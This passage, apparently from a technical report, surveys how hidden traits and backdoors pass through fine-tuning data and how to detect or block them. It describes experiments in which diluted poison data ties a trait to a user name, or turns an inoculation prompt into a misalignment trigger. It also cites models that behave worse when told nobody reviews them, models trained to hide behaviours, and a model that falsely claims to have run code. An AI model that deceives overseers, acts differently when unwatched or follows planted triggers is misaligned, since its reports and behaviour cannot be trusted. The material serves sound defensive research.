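A more conventional approach would be to train one student on all the data and penalise it for straying from any of the teachers. Narang and colleagues prove that this penalty pulls the student towards an average of the teachers' probabilities, either the ordinary mean or the geometric mean, depending on how one measures the distance. The geometric mean of 0.20 and 0.02 is about 0.063 before normalising, which is still about three times the unaffected teacher's probability.

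The minimum rule has a weakness when teachers disagree about every token. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. One teacher gives them 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, and another gives them 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The minimum rule produces roughly 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. The third token, which the original model preferred, becomes the least likely because the first teacher gave it only 0.03.

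Narang and colleagues therefore offer a second rule that compares each teacher with the original model. If every teacher has raised a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest increase. If every teacher has lowered it, the rule applies the smallest decrease. Otherwise, it keeps the original probability. It then normalises the probabilities as before. In this example, it returns exactly 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

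### How well consensus works

The first of three main experiments used visible markers. Two datasets of 1,000 answers taught Qwen3-8B to end each answer with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The student trained with the minimum rule ended 94% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either prefix.

The second experiment replaced the prefixes with hidden signals. Each dataset mixed joke examples with number sequences from a teacher with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. With the base-relative rule, the student kept the joke in 86% of answers. It named the panda in 5.15% of answers, up from 4.6% before training, and the eagle in 19.6%, down from 19.8%.

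The third experiment was closer to a real product. Narang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm. All four datasets contained the same examples of this task, plus medical advice that was harmful in some datasets and sound in others. The table shows the results when three of the four contained harmful advice.

| Method | Requests recognised | Harmful medical answers |
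|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.8% | 1.3% |
| Training on all the data together | 86.1% | 42.5% |
| Averaging the four LoRA adapters | 87.2% | 36.3% |
| Minimum rule, before step 3 | 87.8% | 16.3% |
| Base-relative rule, before step 3 | 86.9% | 3.8% |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 86.7% | 2.5% |

The base-relative rule kept nearly all of the useful skill and removed nearly all of the harm, even though most of the sources were harmful. One sound source was enough to block the harmful ones. The medical figures come from only 80 answers per method, so the difference between 3.8% and 2.5% is a single answer.

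Another medical experiment had worse results. Five of its six datasets contained harmful advice, and all six trained the model to add a joke. The combined teachers gave harmful advice in 5 of 320 answers, but the student gave it in 12 and left out the joke more often. The two evaluations were not fully matched, so the final training step may not fully explain the difference. A model trained on all the data together gave 28 harmful answers.

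Requiring unanimity can also remove what the user wants. When one of four datasets lacked the joke, the minimum rule eliminated it. Narang and colleagues restored it in 104 of 128 answers by requiring only three teachers to agree. In the medical experiment, though, the same setting produced 1 harmful answer in 80 with one bad source and 36 in 80 with three. The number of teachers required has to be larger than the number that might share a fault, and the user usually doesn't know how many might.

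Differences in wording cause a similar difficulty. Two datasets taught the same joke, but one introduced it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". The minimum rule kept the joke in only 5 of 128 answers. Adding a step that compares the meaning of short continuations raised this to 111. Long mathematics solutions from different authors differ in many more ways than one label, so consensus on them could be much harder to find.

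### Whether public datasets are independent enough

The method assumes that different sources have different faults. Narang and colleagues did not test this assumption on datasets collected by different people. In their first experiment, they generated the answers with one model, Qwen3-8B, and gave it different instructions for each dataset. They also warn that one attacker could publish several datasets under different names and so create false agreement.

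Public datasets often have a common origin even without an attacker, because many use the same few teachers or reuse data from the same older datasets. If the company finds three more sets of solutions from different publishers, all of them might contain answers from the same fine-tuned Qwen. If that model flattered its users, all the teachers would move in the same direction, and the consensus rule would treat flattery as part of the task.

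Datasets that share a generator can still work, because two datasets from an unmodified Qwen with different system prompts could have quite different faults, as in the joke experiments. With a unanimous rule, an unwanted trait survives only if every source teaches it, so the company needs at least one source without the trait. Duplicate rows would expose direct copying between the datasets, but the company would need the publishers' records or a classifier to detect two separate runs of the same flawed teacher.

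Creating one trustworthy source and adding it to the others gains little, because a unanimous rule keeps only what that source also teaches. The company might as well train on it alone. Consensus is useful to people who have several plausible sources and can't tell which to trust, but with four datasets it requires five fine-tuning runs, plus a generation step that runs all four teachers for every token.

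### Combining several datasets from one teacher

If all the datasets come from one teacher, they probably share its faults. Egan and colleagues use this in their method, STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), which looks for a change that every dataset causes to about the same extent. They assume that a teacher's disposition affects everything it writes, while the skills it passes on vary from task to task.

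The user fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each of m datasets and records the change in the weights, Δⱼ, for each one. The average change is Δ̄. The scatter matrix S measures how the changes differ around that average:

S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

The estimated direction of the trait is then

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

If directions vary independently, S⁻¹ divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes an average of 1 with a variance of 0.01, because every dataset trains it almost equally. A skill contributes an average of 3 with a variance of 2.25, because some datasets train it much more than others. The skill is three times as large as the trait in the plain average, but after the division the trait has a weight of 100 and the skill has a weight of 1.33.

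Egan and colleagues prove a bound on the error. They define the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by the square of its mean, which is 0.01 for the trait in this example and 0.25 for the skill. The share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most the square of the ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skill's, here 0.04² or 0.16%, plus small errors from the assumptions. One assumption is that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. If flattery made a model better at mathematics, datasets that taught more mathematics would also teach more flattery, and the method would fail to distinguish the two.

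The LoRA adapters in the experiments contained about 20 million numbers, so S would have about 20 million rows and columns. But with nine datasets, S contains at most eight independent directions, and a standard identity reduces inverting it to inverting a nine-by-nine matrix.

### Removing the direction STIFLE finds

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, nine favourite animals and ten tasks. Six tasks asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The others were writing code, solving school mathematics problems, answering common-sense questions and summarising news. For each task, Egan and colleagues estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and then removed it from the adapter they had set aside:

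θ(α) = θ₀ + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û

Here θ₀ is the original model and Δ is the change from fine-tuning. At α = 0 the edit changes nothing, and at α = 1 it removes the whole component of Δ along û. In every case, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference without hurting performance on the task, though no suitable measure of performance was available for code.

Larger values of α brought the preference back. Between about 1 and 5, the model named the animal again and its performance dropped sharply. Between 5 and 8, it mentioned the animal even when asked for its least favourite or for the capital of France, and above 8 it wrote nonsense. A user who doesn't know the trait can look for it by deliberately setting α too high and seeing what the model keeps mentioning. They can then write a test for that trait and look for the smallest α that removes it.

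STIFLE thus doesn't require anyone to name the trait in advance, but a person still has to recognise it. An animal that turns up in an answer about Paris is easy to spot, but a tendency to agree with the user might be much harder to recognise in the output of a damaged model. The method also returns a direction whether or not there is a trait to find, and that direction could represent something harmless that the teacher does everywhere, such as writing in short paragraphs.

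The evidence is narrow in other ways. Egan and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model with rank-8 adapters. They gave the teacher the same system prompt for every task, which probably made its trait unusually consistent. A fine-tuned teacher might show its trait strongly in conversation but weakly in code. They also did not test backdoors, which are designed to appear only in some contexts.

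The company has only one dataset from its suspected teacher. It could split the solutions into algebra, geometry and so on, but all the parts would teach much the same skill. Mathematical ability might then appear as consistently across the parts as the trait does, and removing the shared direction could remove the ability the company wanted to train. With the teacher's weights, the company could generate data for other tasks, but it could also test the teacher directly.

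### Blocking a trait that the user can name

A user may learn what to worry about from an audit, a filter or the publisher. They can then use easier measures, none of which requires generating new answers.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. Because the instruction already makes the model show the trait, the model's weights need to change less to fit the examples. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction added during training was "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

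The owl experiment is an ideal case for this method because the teacher was the student model with a system prompt about owls. Given the same prompt, the student would assign exactly the teacher's probabilities to every number. If the answers are unfiltered samples at temperature 1, the average gradient is then zero, so the student has nothing to learn from them. If a teacher acquired its trait through fine-tuning, there is no such prompt to reuse, and the user has to find an instruction with a similar effect. A prompt recovered by SALVE might work, but it would protect only against what it describes.

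In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on other bad behaviour in four settings. To stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they told it during training to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". This reduced how much the model learned to cheat.

Another defence is to leave out of the loss the divergence tokens, which are the positions where teachers with different traits would write different things. Nief and colleagues reported that this eliminated the effect. To find these tokens, the user has to run the teacher, or a good copy of it, with the suspected trait and with some alternatives. Choosing which tokens to skip is also a form of selection, and Long and Paulo's experiment with random numbers showed that skipping selected tokens can itself create a preference. The user should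 therefore compare the result with a run that skips the same number of tokens at random.

A third approach watches the student during training and stops it from moving in the direction of the trait. Blank and colleagues had shown that undoing the trait's steering vector after training removes more than half of a preference. Liu and colleagues intervene earlier. They prepare a fixed set of answers and measure how the student's probabilities for them change. From these changes they compute a single number, δ, which shows how far the student has drifted towards the trait. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

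L = L₀ + λ[max(0, δ − b)² + max(0, a − δ)²]

Between the limits a and b the penalty is zero and training proceeds as normal. Outside them it grows quickly.

For a Qwen student of a misaligned teacher, the penalty reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. The result varied considerably between runs. Animal preferences in the same model also fell (see table).

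| Animal | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |

In Llama, the penalty also reduced the owl preference from 17.8% to 0.6%, but it lowered accuracy on the number task by about four percentage points. A broader penalty on any departure from the original model did worse, lowering accuracy by about 12 points in Qwen for the same reduction in malicious answers. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that regularisation can leave a simple trait in place while preventing the model from learning the details of a task.

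None of these defences blocks traits other than the ones it targets. A user who blocks flattery could still get a model that lies about its mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested two traits together, but they don't know whether the method would work with a long list, or whether longer training could let a trait into the model another way.

### Dilution and homeopathic learning

Mixing in clean data is the easiest measure, and many developers already do it to add variety. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a result by Schrodi and colleagues in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly ended the transfer of a preference. But the preference for Reagan in the experiment by Feng and colleagues faded more slowly, so developers cannot rely on any particular percentage.

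However, Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that clean data can have the opposite effect. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher instructed to answer only in German continued number sequences for a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these sequences never answered in German. They then added 100,000 sequences that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on only the original 5,000 sequences produced no German, so the longer training was not the cause.

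They also varied the share of sequences from the German teacher while keeping the total at 30,000. The rate of German was zero when the share was 0% or 100%, and highest, at 58.7%, when it was 30%. When they removed all names from the prompts, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

They propose a simple regression as the explanation. The German teacher's sequences share two features, the number task and the name Michael, and nothing in that dataset shows which one goes with German. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and since the task is much more prominent than one name, the student links German mainly to the task. An ordinary chat has no number task, so the German never appears. The clean sequences contain the same task without the German, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name.

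In the model, the fraction of the trait that appears in a chat mentioning Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind gives 0.76. Adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

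The close match with the experiment is weak evidence because they chose the constants to illustrate the idea. The general pattern is better evidence, since the formula also accounts for the peak at a middling share and for the minimum number of poisoned examples needed. The formula does not explain why 50,000 poisoned sequences were enough to teach Gemma the German habit without any clean data.

Homeopathic learning doesn't depend on hidden signals or a shared base model. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 answers, again for the user Michael, that gave old-fashioned names for birds. The model rarely took on a nineteenth-century manner in other conversations. After they added 20,000 answers that gave other users modern bird names, it took on that manner with Michael 72% of the time.

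### Misalignment that appears only in the mixture

The most worrying version involves inoculation prompts. Clarke and colleagues took 970 examples of a model cheating on small tasks and gave each one a system prompt that asked for cheating. Qwen3-8B trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to general questions about 7% of the time with the prompt in place, compared with 4% before training. They then replaced four fifths of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt. This left only 194 examples of cheating, but the rate of misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt rose to 16%. With the ordinary prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

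The prompt meant to contain the bad behaviour had become a trigger for it. A similar prompt also raised the rate, to 9.5%, so an attacker could trigger the behaviour without the exact words, and a user could do so by accident. These figures come from the worst point in each training run, and a rate of 16% is still far below what a deliberately misaligned model would show. But a developer who tested the suspect examples on their own would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

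The type of clean data mattered. Replacing the honest answers gave 9.7% with general instructions from Alpaca, 8.8% with programming instructions, and 6.0% with mathematics problems from GSM8K, which was slightly less than the result from the suspect examples alone. Clean data seems to be most dangerous when it closely resembles the suspect data but lacks some feature that marks the suspect data.

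Ordinary datasets are full of such features. One publisher puts "Solve step by step" before every problem, another puts final answers in a box, and a third leaves a model's name in the system prompt. If only one source has a fault, its formatting could become the cue for that fault. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising these marks before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this. Their experiments used small models and data constructed to produce the effect, so it is unknown how often it happens by accident.

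Dilution therefore tends to weaken a trait that would otherwise appear everywhere, but it can strengthen one that is tied to a cue. Since a developer rarely knows which kind of trait a dataset contains, the only safe approach is to test the final mixture, with the proportions and prompts that the real training will use.

### What the mathematics company should do

The company has only one dataset, probably generated by a model related to its own, and no particular trait in mind, so it can't use consensus, STIFLE or the defences that need a named trait. The company doesn't need the old solutions, because many current models can solve school mathematics problems. It should keep the problems and have a model built on a different base model write new solutions.

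If the company doesn't need to use Qwen, it could instead keep the solutions and fine-tune a model from another family. That gives the same protection against signals that depend on a shared base, and it may be cheaper. But the solutions would still contain any visible habits of the unknown teacher, whereas regenerating them lets the company choose a new teacher and test it first.

In Conmy's experiments, Gemma 3 27B passed a slight gloominess to a Qwen student, while Llama 3.1 70B served as the more cheerful comparison. For a tutor that pupils often contradict, Llama would be a better teacher, as would a newer model that has passed the same test. The company should run the teacher without a special system prompt and record its exact version and settings, which the public dataset lacked.

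The old solutions are still useful as an answer key, since the publisher kept only those with correct final answers. The company can generate four solutions to each problem and keep the first one that reaches the right answer. It should not ask a model to choose the best of the four, because that would bring back the problem of selection. At 300 tokens per solution, the total is 60 million tokens, which one rented server could produce in about a day.

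Some problems will have no correct solution after four attempts. Filling those gaps with the old Qwen solutions would be a mistake, because the suspect text would then appear only on the hardest problems, alongside thousands of clean solutions in the same format. A model learned to answer Michael in German from a similar mix of data. The company can try a stronger model on the hard problems or leave them out, though leaving them out would make the dataset somewhat easier.

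Finally, it should give the new solutions and its own tutoring examples the same format and system prompt, and train on the combined set. A trial run on the solutions alone could miss a behaviour that the model learns only from the combination.

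## Testing the trained model against a control

Regenerating the solutions left the mathematics company without answers to some of its hardest problems, so it may still want to use the original 50,000. The most direct way to find out how they would affect its model is to train copies of the model on them and test the copies. But fine-tuning on any mathematics solutions can change a model's other answers, so the company also has to train copies on a matched control dataset and ask both groups the same questions.

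Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) made such a comparison in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They repeated the owl experiment's procedure with favourite animals, actors and politicians, using chess openings as well as number sequences. They cut every dataset to 10,000 examples and trained students with five random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples.

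Qwen2.5-7B students trained on control data named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while students of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. The datasets can look almost identical. A classifier trained to tell the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from control numbers scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing trained models can therefore reveal an influence that comparing the datasets would miss.

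The company should also test the untrained model, in case the control training itself changes behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on secure code, which was supposed to be harmless, shifted one model by 0.275 on the paper's measure of misaligned behaviour. No other control produced a shift above 0.090.

### Building the control without the original teacher

Ideally, the original teacher would write the control solutions without the suspected trait, but the company doesn't have that teacher. As in the audit, the best substitute is an unmodified copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the company's classifier identified. The company should keep the copy's first correct solution to each problem. If the copy fails on 4,000 problems, the company should remove those problems from the suspect data too. Otherwise, only one group of students would practise on the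 hardest problems. The layout, the training settings and any added tutoring examples should also be the same for both groups.

If the classifier had found no likely author, the company could have used its own untrained student model to write the control, since that model has no trait that the student lacks. But the two datasets would then differ in style and skill as well as in any hidden signal. A second control, written by a model from another family, would show how much an ordinary change of author affects the answers.

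Preference data needs a different control because the signal may lie in which pairs were selected. The best control is a random sample of pairs from the larger collection that the dataset came from. If that collection is unavailable, the user can keep the pairs and randomly choose which answer in each to mark as preferred, but this tests only for a signal in the labels.

### How many answers to collect

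Suppose the control students agree with a pupil's wrong answer 5% of the time, and the company wants to notice if the suspect data raises this to 10%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

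n = 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

Smaller changes need many more answers. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per model.

Testing many traits also requires more answers. With 100 traits and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the company should expect about five false alarms even if the dataset is harmless. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, leaving 0.05% for each. This raises z₁ to 3.48 and n to about 1,030. If every trait has its own questions, each model must give about 103,000 answers. The answers should come from many different questions, because a thousand answers to the same question contain much less information than the formula assumes.

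### Why more answers do not replace more training runs

The formula treats each model as fixed, so it can show only that two particular models differ. Two copies trained on the same data with different seeds can differ as well. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the company trains m copies on each dataset, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(2[σ² + p(1 − p)/n] / m)

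where p is the typical rate. More answers reduce only the second term in the brackets. The table shows the result for σ = 4 percentage points and a rate of 7.5%.

| Training runs per dataset | Answers per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 430 | 2.7 points |
| 11 | 430 | 1.8 points |

With one run per dataset, even 10,000 answers leave an error larger than the five-point rise the company wants to detect. The company would need about eleven runs per dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

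σ has to come from experiments. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points in test accuracy across three runs that differed only in their seed. Three runs give a very rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The estimate is also for accuracy rather than traits, so the company should measure the variation in its own runs.

Seeds also affect conclusions about misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds, and collected 720 answers from each trained model. With one seed but not the other, three of the models were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code. For one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with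 the first seed and 2.06 with the second.

Generating the data also involves chance. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate a dataset affected the transfer of a preference much more than the training seed did. The company should therefore generate several control datasets and train a model on each. If one of them shifts the model as much as the suspect data does, the suspect data's shift is weak evidence about the original teacher. That shift still matters when deciding whether to use the suspect file, because the company would be training on that file.

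The simplest analysis treats each run as a single observation. Suppose each side has eight runs, and every suspect run has a higher rate than every control run. If the datasets had the same effect, all 12,870 ways of dividing the sixteen runs into two groups of eight would be equally likely. Only two of these put all the higher rates on one side, so the chance of such a split is about 0.016%. This is below the 0.05% limit for 100 traits, but seven runs per side would be too few to get below that limit.

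A plan that needs less compute is to use three or four runs per side to find traits that seem to have changed, then test only those traits on new runs with new questions. A complete experiment with 10,000 number sequences took Nief and colleagues just under an hour on one GPU. The company's solutions are longer and there are more of them, so sixteen runs might take a few hundred GPU-hours.

### Choosing the questions

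The company should first test for the faults that would do the most damage in its product. It can have a simulated pupil insist on a wrong answer, ask for help with cheating, or mention being unhappy. It should also test for general problems such as dishonesty and dangerous advice.

Open-ended prompts can reveal traits that nobody thought to test for. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences that did not steer the model towards a harmful answer, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed this sentence by ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code threatened the other person with a gun. This matters because Zhao and Zhong found that a student model may change more in a related trait than in the teacher's own trait.

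The company can also show a language model both groups' answers and ask how they differ. According to *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), this method revealed that a model fine-tuned to give harmful advice also wrote much shorter answers and made factual errors. The company should treat such findings as hypotheses and test them on new answers.

The answers also need careful scoring. Nief and colleagues point out that a program that searches for "wolf" also counts "wolverine". Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students of animal-loving teachers gave a clear answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for control students. A program that counted only clear answers would have missed that change. As in the audit, whoever scores the answers should not know which group each answer came from.

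A trait may appear only in the prompt format used in training, so some questions should copy the layout and system prompt of the mathematics data. Others should use the product's format or no system prompt. The training format does not always produce the strongest effect. Nief and colleagues used a teacher that preferred owls to train students with the default Qwen system prompt. These students named the owl in 10.9% of answers when that text was the system prompt, as in training, but in 46.0% when it appeared at the start of the user's message. The control students should be tested in the same formats, since changing the format can alter the answers by itself.

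### Triggers that ordinary questions miss

A model with a backdoor can pass any number of ordinary tests. If it gives no harmful answers to 10,000 questions, the company can be fairly confident that the rate of harmful answers to similar questions is below about 0.03%. But if none of the questions contained the backdoor's trigger, the test didn't measure how the model responds to it.

The company can search the dataset for odd phrases, names and layouts that recur, and add them to its test questions. It can also test for a behaviour it fears without knowing what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour while training only a small, random part of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should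 learn to show it openly with fewer trainable weights than a model that lacks it.

Kane and colleagues tested this on five pairs of models, each with one member that misbehaved only when told in its system prompt that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the two models in a pair, but training 5% of the weights did. The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adapter's weights brought out this habit at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the model was not known to produce, did not appear at all when only 5% of the weights were trained.

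To use this method, the company would give both groups of students the same examples of flattery and see which group learned to flatter more easily. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Methods that need no guess about the trait

Activation-matched fine-tuning, introduced in September 2026, looks for unusual behaviour without a description of the trait or its trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a clean public model. They train the clean one to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measure the remaining difference on a new prompt x:

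D(x) = Σ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

where rₗ and sₗ are the activations of the retrained clean model and the suspect at layer l, and the sum covers all layers. If the ordinary prompts never activate the hidden behaviour, the clean model doesn't learn it, so prompts at or near the trigger should give a large D.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on twelve suspect models, eight of which had backdoors, using 518 groups of ten prompts. One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. On a version of D that compares only the direction of the activations, general prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who read the highest-scoring prompts could have worked out roughly what the trigger was.

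Results were weaker for political censorship, where sensitive questions about China stood out clearly in Qwen2.5-7B but not in DeepSeek-7B. The team also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising differences from the clean model during training. At one setting, the related prompts fell from first to 31st, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time.

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no hidden behaviour. The method is unlikely to find an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and placed a few prompt groups close to the triggers. A language model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance.

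For hidden signals, the method's most important limitation is that it only works when the behaviour appears under a narrow condition. If a tutor flatters everyone, the clean model will learn to flatter too from the ordinary prompts, and the difference will disappear. The company should therefore use this method to look for triggers and rely on the controlled comparison for broad traits.

Auditing agents automate more of the investigation. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. Access to the data mattered because it let the agent find a cipher or trigger and use it in its questions. When the agent could only question the models, it detected 1.4% of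 attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The agent had the most trouble with number sequences from a misaligned teacher. When it did flag them, it had often mistaken phrases such as "just the numbers" for an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. It also flagged some harmless fine-tuning, partly because even ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. Their auditing agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. The agent's best tool used another model to generate many varied openings for the audited model to complete. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

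In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The adapter produced at least some correct reports for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, but also false ones, especially when applied to the clean base model. *WaXup* (2026) describes a change to the adapter's training that produced more correct reports. An auditor could apply such an adapter to both the suspect and control students and ignore reports that appear equally often in both.

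*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that a fine-tuned model and its base model give to possible next tokens in ordinary web text, then lists the tokens that most often show the largest increases. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. The method also worked on a student model that had acquired a love of cats through subliminal learning. The company could replace the base model with a control student, so that increases in the scores of mathematical words caused by both datasets would largely cancel out.

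The table compares the results reported for these methods. The success rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and tasks.

| Method | Reported success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models | The cut-off flags the top 5% of prompt groups by design |
| Agent with data and both models (Egler and colleagues) | 56.2% of audits of harmful models | 1% of audits of harmless models |
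| Agent with chat only (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 35.5% of audits | Not measured, since every model had a hidden behaviour |
| Same agent with its best tool | 58.0% of audits | Not measured |
| Same agent with an introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | 59% of audits | High for the adapter's own reports, with no single rate given |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | More than a third of planted biases | It returns a list of tokens for any model |

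The 1% in the second row is one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models, so the rate on other datasets could be quite different. Newer agents would probably find more. But most of these models learned one narrow behaviour, which may make them unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns of this after finding clear traces of such training in 33 models.

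### What the company should do with the result

If the company finds no difference, it should first work out how large a difference it could have missed. With eight runs per dataset, 1,030 answers per run and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs, the 95% interval extends about 1.8 points either side of the measured difference. If both groups flatter pupils 5% of the time, a true rise of more than about two points is unlikely.

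The company should also check that its test works by training a few students on solutions from a Qwen teacher told to flatter users. If those students show no change either, the test cannot detect flattery passed on in this way. If they do change, the company can reasonably use the original solutions, provided its search for triggers also found nothing. It should repeat the comparison if it later changes the base model, training settings or data mixture. A different model could respond differently. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, preferences often passed from Qwen teachers to Qwen students, but hardly at all from Ministral 8B teachers to Ministral 8B students.

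The suspect students might differ from the control students in a way that harms no pupil, such as naming the octopus as their favourite animal in 30% of answers rather than 3%. That would still suggest that the teacher was not an unmodified Qwen and that its traits can reach the student. The company should then look for other changes, using more open-ended questions and tools such as Diff Mining. Since it can regenerate most of the solutions, leaving out the hardest problems is probably better than accepting data from an unknown teacher. Someone with irreplaceable data might accept the octopus preference if further tests found nothing worse.

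If the suspect students agree with wrong answers 10% of the time and the control students 5%, the company should withhold the model and repeat the test for this trait with new seeds and questions. If the difference persists, the company should discard all the solutions from that source, since deleting only the worst examples would probably leave the trait in place.

Stopping training earlier may help a user who cannot replace the data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, when insecure code caused misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Hidden signals may not follow the same pattern, so the user would have to compare the earlier version of the model with control students at the same point in training.

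The company should also withdraw any data its affected students generated, because that data could pass the trait to other models with the same base. It should send the publisher the file's hash, the training settings, the questions and the results for both groups, so others can repeat the test.
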